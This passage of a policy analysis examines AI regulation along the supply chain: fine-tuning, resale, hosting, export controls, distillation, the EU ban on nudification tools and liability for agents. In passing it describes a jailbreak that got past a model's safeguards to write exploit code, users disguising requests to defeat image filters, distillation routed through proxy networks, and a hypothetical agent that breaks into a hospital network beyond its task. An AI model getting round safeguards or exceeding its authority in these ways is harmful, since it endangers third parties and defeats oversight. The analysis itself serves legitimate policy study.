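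The proposed test is clearly better at finding dangerous modifications than the one-third rule. Its weak point is the word "knowingly", because a downstream developer that never checks the safeguards can truthfully say it did not know they were gone. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the original developer to publish a short safety test and commercial downstream developers to run it again after fine-tuning. This would take a travel company perhaps an afternoon, and after a bad result the company would know about the problem, so the rule would apply to it.

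The hobbyist would probably not register. Requiring registration would still be useful, because failing to register would itself be an offence and an authority could act before anyone misused the model. However, Williams and colleagues would not start with such a law. They would first issue guidance and set binding rules for the original developers, then monitor harm from modified models and add duties for downstream developers if enough of it appeared. This order is reasonable for most harms but harder to defend for pathogens, because the first clear evidence could be an outbreak.

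A legislature can also ban modifications made for a particular purpose. In its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the British government proposed making it a crime to deal in AI models optimised to create sexual images of children. Such a rule needs no compute threshold and can apply to one person with one computer. It works because a model optimised for that purpose has no lawful use, whereas a model that is very good at virology has many.

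### Use bans after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes little difference to a use ban. Suppose a consultancy trains Halden on 20,000 voice clips labelled "resentful", "bored" or "content" and sells the result to the call centre. The call centre would break the EU's ban by using this version on its staff, just as it would by using the original Halden. The same is true if the call centre's own technician does the training, or if the call centre downloads a version that a stranger has modified.

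The fine-tuning may even help the authority, because it leaves evidence of purpose. With the original Halden, an inspector had to rely on the managers' questions for this. After fine-tuning, there are also labelled clips, an invoice and probably a report on how accurately the model detects resentment. In Texas, where the state must prove intent to discriminate, training data with lower scores for foreign accents would be some of the best evidence it could find.

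The consultancy is likely to be liable in the EU too. It was unclear whether the integrator had sold its transcription tool "for this specific purpose", but the consultancy would find it hard to deny that purpose after labelling thousands of voices by mood and selling the product to an employer. The case against it would be weaker if it had only published the modified weights, since Article 5 refers to systems and someone else would have to build the tool. The case would also be weaker if the consultancy had trained the model to write captions for deaf viewers. The call centre would be breaking the ban either way.

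For pathogens, criminal law likewise applies to the attacker, whoever modified the model. It is much less certain to apply to the hobbyist who removed Halden's safeguards and published the result. It generally punishes people for helping with a crime only if they knew about it or intended to help, and the hobbyist may never have heard of the attacker.

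## How resale and hosting affect each kind of rule

Each resale puts another company between a model's developer and the person who uses it, though it does not change the model as fine-tuning does. Suppose Halden's developer keeps the model closed and licenses it to the cloud host, which lists it in an online marketplace. The integrator buys access there and builds the meeting assistant. An office-software reseller then buys 500 licences for the assistant and sells 40 of them to the call centre.

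### What each sale hides

The developer's customer is now the cloud host. The developer can see how much the marketplace sold and perhaps the integrator's name, but not the prompts users send. Amazon, for example, has told customers of Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, that the models' developers cannot see their prompts, a promise that banks and hospitals have good reasons to want.

The integrator told the host on a form that it makes office software. The integrator can log every question, but the reseller registered all 500 licences in its own name, so the logs would trace a question about which employees sound resentful only to the reseller. The reseller has the call centre's address but has never seen the questions. An authority could trace the question to the call centre by combining the integrator's logs with the reseller's invoices, provided that it asks before the logs are deleted.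 If the integrator deletes them after 30 days and an employee complains after three months, the evidence outside the call centre is gone.

Buyers also know less about what they are buying. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on an open model from Moonshot AI. A customer who wants to read a model's safety tests must first find out which model the product uses.

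### Usage policies passed down by contract

Developers try to recover some of this control through contracts. Halden's developer can write a usage policy that forbids weapons work and reading employees' emotions, then add a flow-down clause, which requires the host to impose the same policy on its own customers. The integrator then has to pass it on to the reseller, and the reseller to the call centre. The contracts can also require each seller to check who its customers are, keep logs, report breaches and close an account when the developer asks.

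Logging is often the hardest term to agree on. Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic admits that this requirement has real drawbacks in its dealings with customers, but defends it as a way to investigate jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards.

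The chain of contracts depends on sellers being willing to report their own customers, even though they lose sales by doing so. If the reseller, the integrator and the host each pass on four out of five breaches they hear about, the developer learns of about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Each company can also normally sue only the company it dealt with directly. Still, the clauses let a seller cut off a suspicious customer without proving a crime, and they make it harder for a seller that has signed them to claim it didn't know about the restrictions.

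### Duties along the chain in EU law

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply to companies regardless of their contracts. A developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation covers, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the kinds of data used to train it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to answer further requests for necessary information, normally within 14 days. This information should help the integrator understand Halden's limits, but it doesn't give the developer any information about the call centre.

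The Act has importers and distributors of AI systems, but not of models, and most of their duties concern high-risk systems. Suppose the integrator is American and also sells a tool that warns call centres when customers are getting angry. The EU permits this but classes emotion recognition as high-risk, with duties that begin in December 2027. The companies in the chain would then have these roles:

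| Role under the Act | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The American integrator | Assess the system, manage its risks and document it |
| Importer | An Irish firm that first sells the tool in the EU under the integrator's name | Check that the provider has assessed and documented the system and appointed an EU representative; keep key papers for ten years |
| Distributor | A German reseller further down the chain | Check the CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), the accompanying papers and the instructions |
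| New provider | A reseller that puts its own name on the tool | All the provider's duties |

Importers and distributors must not sell a system that they have reason to think breaks the rules. They do not have to ask what the buyer plans to do with it, so a German reseller could check all the required documents correctly and still sell the tool to a company that uses it on its own staff.

The rebranding rule in Article 25 stops a company from presenting a product as its own while leaving responsibility with a supplier the buyer has never heard of. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. The two companies may agree to divide the duties differently, which makes sense when the reseller has changed only the logo and has no engineers. The rule does not apply to rebranding the ordinary meeting assistant, because taking minutes is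 not high-risk.

A developer outside the EU can also decline to serve the European market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU but an integrator sells a product containing the model there, the integrator counts as the model's provider. The integrator would then have to document a model it did not train, and the developer may not want to help.

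### A reseller who asks no questions

The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work applies to the call centre no matter how many companies handled the assistant before it. The ban is much less likely to apply to the office-software reseller. "Placing on the market" covers only the first supply in the EU, which the integrator made. The reseller might be "putting into service" by supplying the assistant for its first use, but the Act ties that term to the system's intended purpose, which is taking minutes.

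A reseller that advertised the assistant as a way to find resentful employees would be in a worse legal position. One that sells 40 licences without asking how they will be used is probably safe, which gives it a reason not to ask. A legislature could change this incentive at little expense by requiring sellers of voice-analysis products to get a signed statement of purpose from business customers. Some customers would lie, but their false statements would be evidence against them.

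In the pathogen example, the refusals that the developer has trained into Halden work even in a rebranded copy, without any reseller's help. But the developer needs sellers' help when it restricts access by customer. Suppose verified laboratories may ask Halden detailed virology questions. A university that buys access through the marketplace is the host's customer, so the host has to check the university's identity and tell the developer, or run the check on the developer's behalf. If the university lets a contractor use the account, the university has to check the contractor. If any seller is careless, an outsider can get the version meant for laboratories.

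### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic was already selling one model on different terms to different customers when the American government intervened. It had released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and both use the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

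Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report but disagrees with Anthropic about what it showed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable and that the company refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyberweapon operable, while Anthropic described it as a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it.

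On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian on a work visa in Texas but not an American in Paris, and an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. Sales through intermediaries made compliance harder, since an integrator may know which firms use its product but not the citizenship of their employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed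 internal controls on users' nationality.

On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Customers who had bought access through one of those clouds therefore depended on a second company to get the model back.

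Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quicker warning of serious jailbreaks. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI objected to making this kind of approval process the long-term default.

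The security benefit of the shutdown is doubtful. When Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all of them could produce it. An attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to any of these. But Anthropic was defending its own product when it reported these tests, and the government may have had other reasons for the shutdown. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cites a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

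### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company from then on without the usual public rulemaking process. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

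Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, its answers, and any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees. Export law also covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer containing the code for a cyberattack. The June order restricted any access to the running model.

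Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access alone is probably not an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but the Commerce Department has traditionally taken "release" to mean handing over something like source code. A Fable user gets answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

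The government's best reply may be that a rival can train a copy on a model's answers, so giving access amounts to releasing the model slowly. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes it. The comparison is persuasive, though training on a model's answers may be much easier than reconstructing a program. A control on particular dangerous answers looks easier to defend than one on all access, but the government would have to specify which answers, and the letter did not.

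Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion had built Fable into its own platform and that its complaint relied partly on a contractual right to use the model. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit produced no ruling on whether access is an export, so the department could try the same argument again.

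Anthropic wants the government to be able to block releases, but it objected that the June order lacked a transparent process and a technical basis. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress should set the standards if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. The order shows why the design of a capability limit matters. The government objected to what Fable could do but restricted it according to who was using it, and nobody in the chain could apply that test.

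### Companies that host open models

The government could stop Fable within hours because Anthropic and a few cloud companies ran every copy. It had no such power over Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that an American ban on downloading the weights would be lawful. Just Security warns that export controls on American open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access.

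The largest open models need expensive servers, so most people rent access from companies that have downloaded the weights. These hosts have their customers' names and payment details, and possibly logs, so they can do much of what the developer of a closed model does, such as running filters, closing accounts and withdrawing the model on request.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House had considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped it. By September, according to Sharma, the administration was reportedly considering liability for hosts again. Requiring the guarantee would have come close to a ban, since no host can honestly guarantee that a model is secure. A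 duty to check customers, filter dangerous requests and keep logs would be more realistic.

Control through hosts works best for models too large to run on a private computer. Suppose 100 people want to misuse an open model and 90 of them cannot run it themselves. Careful hosts could stop up to 90 of them, but only if no careless host, at home or abroad, offers the same model. For a compressed Halden that fits on a desktop computer, the number hosts could stop might be closer to ten. The most skilled attackers are also the most likely to run a model on their own.

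A developer that releases open weights can keep some influence over hosts through its licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate separately with Moonshot, apparently for commercial reasons, but a developer could use a similar clause to make hosts check their customers.

Websites that only store a model's weights for download have less control over the model than companies that run it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model's provider is the developer that uploads it to such a site, not the site itself.

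### Checking customers' identities

A customer check can use an identity document to show who opened an account, or a passport to show their nationality, but neither shows what the customer intends. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through its API. A check like this would make the person with the laboratory questions easier to find afterwards and might deter them, but it would not stop someone with a clean record and a real passport.

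Resale weakens the check because a seller usually verifies only its own customer. Suppose an aggregator, a company that sells access to many models through one connection, has 10,000 subscribers who together send Halden a million requests a week. If one subscriber sends the 30 laboratory questions, Halden sees them scattered among the other requests, all from one verified business. Halden could require the aggregator to attach a stable code to each subscriber's requests. It could then review the 30 questions together without learning who sent them, and the aggregator could identify the subscriber if the police asked.

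The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The Biden administration left office without adopting it. Extending the duty to resellers was sensible, because otherwise a banned customer could buy from a reseller.

### Distillation through bought answers

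A company that cannot get a closed model's weights can buy the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is a form of distillation. This usually breaks the developer's terms, so companies that do it on a large scale have to hide who they are.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker might reach in a few months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told PBS that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests was like searching for needles in an enormous haystack. Chan thought that sharing information between American developers would help, since each sees only the requests to its own models.

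In September, American security agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies and aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams and got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If one route closed, software switched to another.

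These figures show that the buying was extensive, but not how much it contributed to the resulting models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, or about a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the model in the earlier calculation. The effect could still be large, because a model can learn far more per token from carefully chosen answers than from ordinary web text.

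The White House has tried to distinguish legitimate distillation from theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened offenders with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts American companies from supplying listed firms without a licence. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's.

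Distillation does not affect the call centre's case, because the EU's ban applies whichever model it uses. In the pathogen case, distillation can defeat a limit on Halden's developer, because the company that trains the copy chooses its safeguards. But the copy learns from Halden's answers, so if Halden refuses detailed virology questions, the buyer has to find that knowledge elsewhere. Filters on dangerous answers therefore also limit what a copy can learn, whoever the customer claims to be. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at hacking. Fable's filters may have kept hacking ability out of any copy, but Moonshot may also have copied less than Washington alleged.

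## Laws that bind both developers and deployers

The EU's newest ban covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It applies to both the companies that supply these systems and the people who use them, with a separate test for each. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

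The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok gained picture-editing tools in late December 2025, and people used them to make and share huge numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allowed the Commission to investigate X because Grok was part of a platform, but it does not cover a separate app that undresses people in photographs, as Seck and Maier (2026) explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. In June, the European Parliament approved the package containing the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

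### Separate tests for suppliers and users

Article 5(1a), in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, forbids a provider to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. It also forbids supplying a system intended for something else if all of these are true:

- the banned output is a reasonably foreseeable result of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions
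- people can reproduce it without significant technical modification
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. According to Recital 12 of the amending law, printed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, someone may retouch holiday photographs with a badly protected editor, and does not break the ban if the editor accidentally produces a nude.

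For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It does not cover cartoons or pictures of people who do not exist. Seck and Maier noted in March that the proposals would not cover many of Grok's images, which showed women in bikinis, and the final text has the same limit. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports a related criticism from a researcher on digital violence, that a fake picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab may badly violate her privacy without being sexually explicit.

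The ban on reading employees' emotions leaves unclear whether a secondary function is enough to trigger it. Article 5(1a) is clearer because its test for providers refers to "capabilities". An ability that nobody advertised is enough if people can easily use it and the safeguards are missing. But recital 12 states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make or edit images. The ban therefore limits providers from releasing an ability without safeguards, while for deployers it is an ordinary ban on use.

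This combination suits intimate images unusually well because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, the public loses little if a model refuses to draw nudes. A general-purpose image editor can comply by refusing to undress any real person. Only a company that wants to sell intimate images has to check that the person depicted consented, and under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

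### Four cases under the ban

Suppose a start-up sells an app that removes the clothes from people in any photograph. Its advertising makes its purpose obvious, so the authority does not need to test how well it works or check what filters it has. A box for customers to tick saying "I have permission" would probably not help the start-up, because it does not record the consent of the person in the picture. A customer who is a deployer also breaks the ban by using the app for this purpose.

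The start-up's fine may be small, because the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of Article 5's two limits (€35 million or 7% of turnover), not the higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). An app maker with €2 million in turnover would pay at most €140,000. Getting the app off the market matters more than the fine. The Commission has used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether such apps are available or spreading on their services and what they have done about it, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

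A developer can break the ban by providing a general image tool with weak safeguards, even if it never intended the tool to be used for a banned purpose. Suppose Halden's developer adds a photo editor to its own chatbot. Testers upload pictures of adults who have agreed to take part, ask the editor to undress them in 200 different ways, and succeed 80 times. Because this result is foreseeable and can be reproduced without modifying the editor, the developer is breaking the ban as the system's provider. It has to add better safeguards or withdraw the editor. A customer who uses the same editor to brighten a wedding photograph is not breaking the ban.

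Testing whether the editor makes child sexual abuse material is harder, because producing the evidence may itself be a crime. Under Recital 13, the ban should not prevent such testing where national law provides a defence for it. A developer therefore needs legal advice in each country before its staff test there.

In the third case, the editor has good safeguards, but a user spends an evening disguising his request until the editor produces a nude image of a colleague. The developer complies with the ban if its safeguards matched the state of the art and dealt with the tricks it could reasonably foresee. If the user counts as a deployer, he breaks the ban, because recital 12 includes people who get around safeguards. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had argued that a system should stay lawful if its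 safeguards take considerable effort to defeat, because nobody can rule out every way around them.

The developer's position can worsen even if the editor does not change. If the user posts his method on a forum and anyone can copy it in a minute, the banned output becomes foreseeable and easy to reproduce. A developer that learns of this and does nothing is soon in the same position as one that released a weakly protected editor.

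In the fourth and hardest case, the developer publishes an image model with open weights, and a stranger fine-tunes it on pornography, deletes the filter and uploads the result. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would hold the stranger liable, not the original developer. Article 5(1a) leads to the same result if the change was a "significant technical modification", but the Act does not define that phrase. If "significant" refers to effort, the original developer could still be responsible, because removing safeguards takes little effort. If it refers to the effect on the system, the original developer is probably not responsible.

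Recital 12 makes some allowance for open releases. When someone reports that people are bypassing the safeguards, the provider's correction has to be reasonable for the specific system, including how the provider distributed it. Nobody can expect the developer to repair copies on private computers, though it could fix the next version and ask hosting sites to remove altered copies. The allowance concerns corrections after release, so the developer still needs adequate safeguards beforehand. For an open model, the useful safeguards are in the weights. Of the measures recital 12 lists, cleaning the training data is likely to last longer than a filter that users can delete.

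Two definitions may put some people in the fourth case outside the ban. Article 5 concerns systems, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights, without an interface, may not have supplied a system. The Act also defines supply on the market as occurring in the course of a commercial activity, even if the product is free. A hobbyist who gives away an altered model for no commercial reason may therefore not be supplying it in the legal sense, though one who charges for downloads is.

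*Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the European consumer group BEUC, warned during the negotiations that the proposed ban might affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. The final wording reduces that danger, but developers of image models still have to guess what "significant" means.

| Case | Supplier | User, if a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| App made for undressing people | Breaks the ban because of its purpose | Breaks the ban by using it for that purpose |
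| General editor with weak safeguards | Breaks the ban until it adds adequate ones | Breaks the ban only by using it to make banned material |
| Well-protected editor that a user defeats | Complies if it also corrects reported misuse | Breaks the ban |
| Open-weight model that a third party alters | The original developer probably complies if the change was significant; the third party may become the provider | Breaks the ban only by using it to make banned material |

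The qualification "if a deployer" matters because many of the people who make these images are private individuals. The Act exempts them, but the Commission's view is that the exemption doesn't cover crimes. Seck and Maier report that from 2027 an EU directive will require every member state to criminalise creating such material and then making it accessible to the public. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague would then probably lose the exemption. If he keeps the picture to himself, whether he is exempt may depend on which country he lives in. The provider's duty protects the colleague in both cases, because an image editor with good safeguards refuses to make the picture whatever he plans to do with it.

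Enforcement also depends on who made the system. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, so one of them would deal with the start-up. The AI Office generally supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, so it would deal with Halden's photo editor. The AI Office's role may help victims of the larger companies' products, because only eight member states had designated a national authority by June, according to Soares. An official at an agency in Luxembourg told her that it could not enforce the Act until the country passed its own law.

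### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

Seck and Maier objected that lawmakers were demanding effective safeguards without saying how effective they must be. No method prevents every banned image, and each provider may set its own standard. Seck and Maier wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work and how well, in enough detail for outside experts to check.

They were writing about the earlier proposals, and recital 12 addresses part of the objection. It lists about eight kinds of measure, including refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and systems for detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider therefore needs evidence that its filter works. Markéta Gregorová, one of the members of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares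 that most providers already have such measures, so the extra cost will be minimal.

But "reliably prevent", in the article, is a stricter standard than "sufficiently reduce", in the recital. Suppose Halden's developer improves its editor so that one in 200 disguised requests succeeds, instead of 80 in 200. If people make a million such requests a year, the editor still produces 5,000 banned images. Under the recital, this might be enough if no competitor does better, but a court could decide that the article, which is binding, requires more.

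A fixed number in the law would remove the doubt, but it would go out of date, and developers would have little reason to do better than it. A standard that follows the state of the art becomes stricter as safeguards improve. Such a standard mostly burdens small suppliers, who cannot easily find out what the best companies do. The Commission could help them by publishing a standard set of test requests and the results that good systems achieve. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll, so the ban began to apply before providers had final guidance.

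A rule that is too strict can also do harm, because a nervous developer may block the medical images, clothing try-on tools and consensual material that Recital 12 protects. Sadia Berdaï, the Luxembourg official, told Soares that the rule is "not a strict prohibition", because it depends on purpose and on how people use a system. That seems right for a technology with so many harmless uses.

Legislators could apply the same structure to other abilities. For pathogens, it would give an authority a legal standard that Halden's developer could not rewrite, whereas the company can rewrite its own framework under California's SB 53. A breach would be much harder to prove than with an editing tool, because anyone can see whether the tool has undressed someone, but finding out whether Halden's answers would help a novice takes an uplift trial.

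### Making both parties pay

A single law can also bind developers and deployers by making both liable. On 30 September 2026, several American senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. The legislation, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, covers hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

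The bill is still a proposal. Graham describes it as already introduced, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), published the same day, calls it upcoming. Roll Call also reports that Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Laws on agents make sense when they bind both developers and deployers, because both may have contributed to the harm. Suppose a delivery firm tells an agent built on Halden to trace lost parcels, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network and causes €50 million of damage. A court finds the firm 70% responsible, because it gave the agent passwords it did not need, and the developer 30% responsible, because it ignored similar behaviour in tests. The firm has only €5 million, so it cannot pay its €35 million share.

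How much the hospital recovers depends on how the law divides the loss. If each party pays only for its own share, the developer pays €15 million and the firm pays the €5 million it has, so the hospital recovers €20 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can recover the full €50 million from the developer, which can then claim the firm's €5 million and ends up paying €45 million.

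Joint liability gives the developer a strong reason to check what its customers do with agents, but it also makes small customers expensive to serve. In this example, it costs the developer an extra €30 million. If one small customer in 10,000 causes such an accident, that adds €3,000 to the expected cost of serving each small customer. The developer might charge more, insist that customers buy insurance, or refuse to sell agents to small firms. A legislature could reduce this effect by capping the developer's share if the developer has tested the agent properly and warned customers about the risks.

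Criminal liability is harder to extend to both developers and deployers. Criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind, and in this example nobody wanted the agent to break in. If the law requires knowledge, a developer can protect itself by not looking for dangerous behaviour. If it requires no guilty state of mind, an engineer could be prosecuted for something that no test would have revealed. Requiring recklessness, meaning that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it, is a sensible middle position. It would cover a developer that saw the behaviour in tests and released the agent anyway.

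Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House proposal of 7 October, concentrates on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the act as draft legislation and reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day. Third parties need the help more than customers do because they have no contract to sue under. The delivery firm has one with its supplier, but the hospital bought nothing from anyone in the chain.

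California's AB 316, which is already law, is more modest but applies to everyone in the chain from developer to deployer. It only removes the defence that the AI acted on its own, so the hospital would still have to prove that the firm or the developer was at fault. For the reasons Shavell gave, all these approaches are better suited to the hacking of a hospital than to harm from a pathogen.

### Dividing the work between Washington and the states

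In the United States, whether a law regulates models or uses may also decide whether the federal government or the states are in charge. Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that would do this only for laws that regulate models. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

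This is much narrower than the moratorium on most state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. The case for the narrower version is fairly strong because a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a different one for each state, whereas employers, schools and therapists already follow state rules. Most state AI bills concern downstream uses, so they would probably survive.

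The laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois probably would not remain in force under the draft. If Congress enacted it in early 2027, its bar on such laws would last until early 2030. Illinois would lose at least its first two annual audits, which start in 2028. Whether the public was better or worse protected would depend on what federal officials did with the new disclosures. The Illinois ban on AI therapy would remain, as would a state's ban on using AI to discriminate.

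Many laws are harder to classify because "targeting" could refer to a law's subject or to its effect. AB 316 does not say how to train a model, but it gives developers a reason to train more carefully, so it might be preempted if effect is enough. A state copy of the EU's ban on intimate images would be even harder to classify. The state could clearly punish people who make the images, and probably companies that sell undressing apps. But a duty to clean training data looks like a rule on development, even though its purpose is to prevent a particular use. The EU put both kinds of rule in one article because each covers some of the other's gaps, but under the House draft a state might be able to enact only half of that article.

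Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the kinds of state law it wants to override, such as those on safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk, and leaving liability and consumer protection laws alone. The Senate draft on blocking unsafe models appears to go further than the House one, because Stan describes it without qualification as overriding state AI laws. Its prospects were poor at the time. Reuters reported that President Trump had called the government's existing powers sufficient, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Neither draft had become law by early December.

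### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to certain kinds of company, such as those that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, instead of to particular models or uses. The rules would cover how a company behaves in general, including how it tests and secures its models and how its own staff use them. Banking law is somewhat similar, in that supervisors examine a large bank's controls as a whole without waiting for one loan to look dangerous.

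Suppose the law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and Halden's developer spends $3 billion. The company has three models: Halden, a small model distilled from Halden, and a research model that it never sells. The distilled model is far below the American compute thresholds, and a rule that applied only at release would miss the research model. A rule based on the company's spending covers all three, and it still applies if the developer lets Halden reason for longer or declines to test it.

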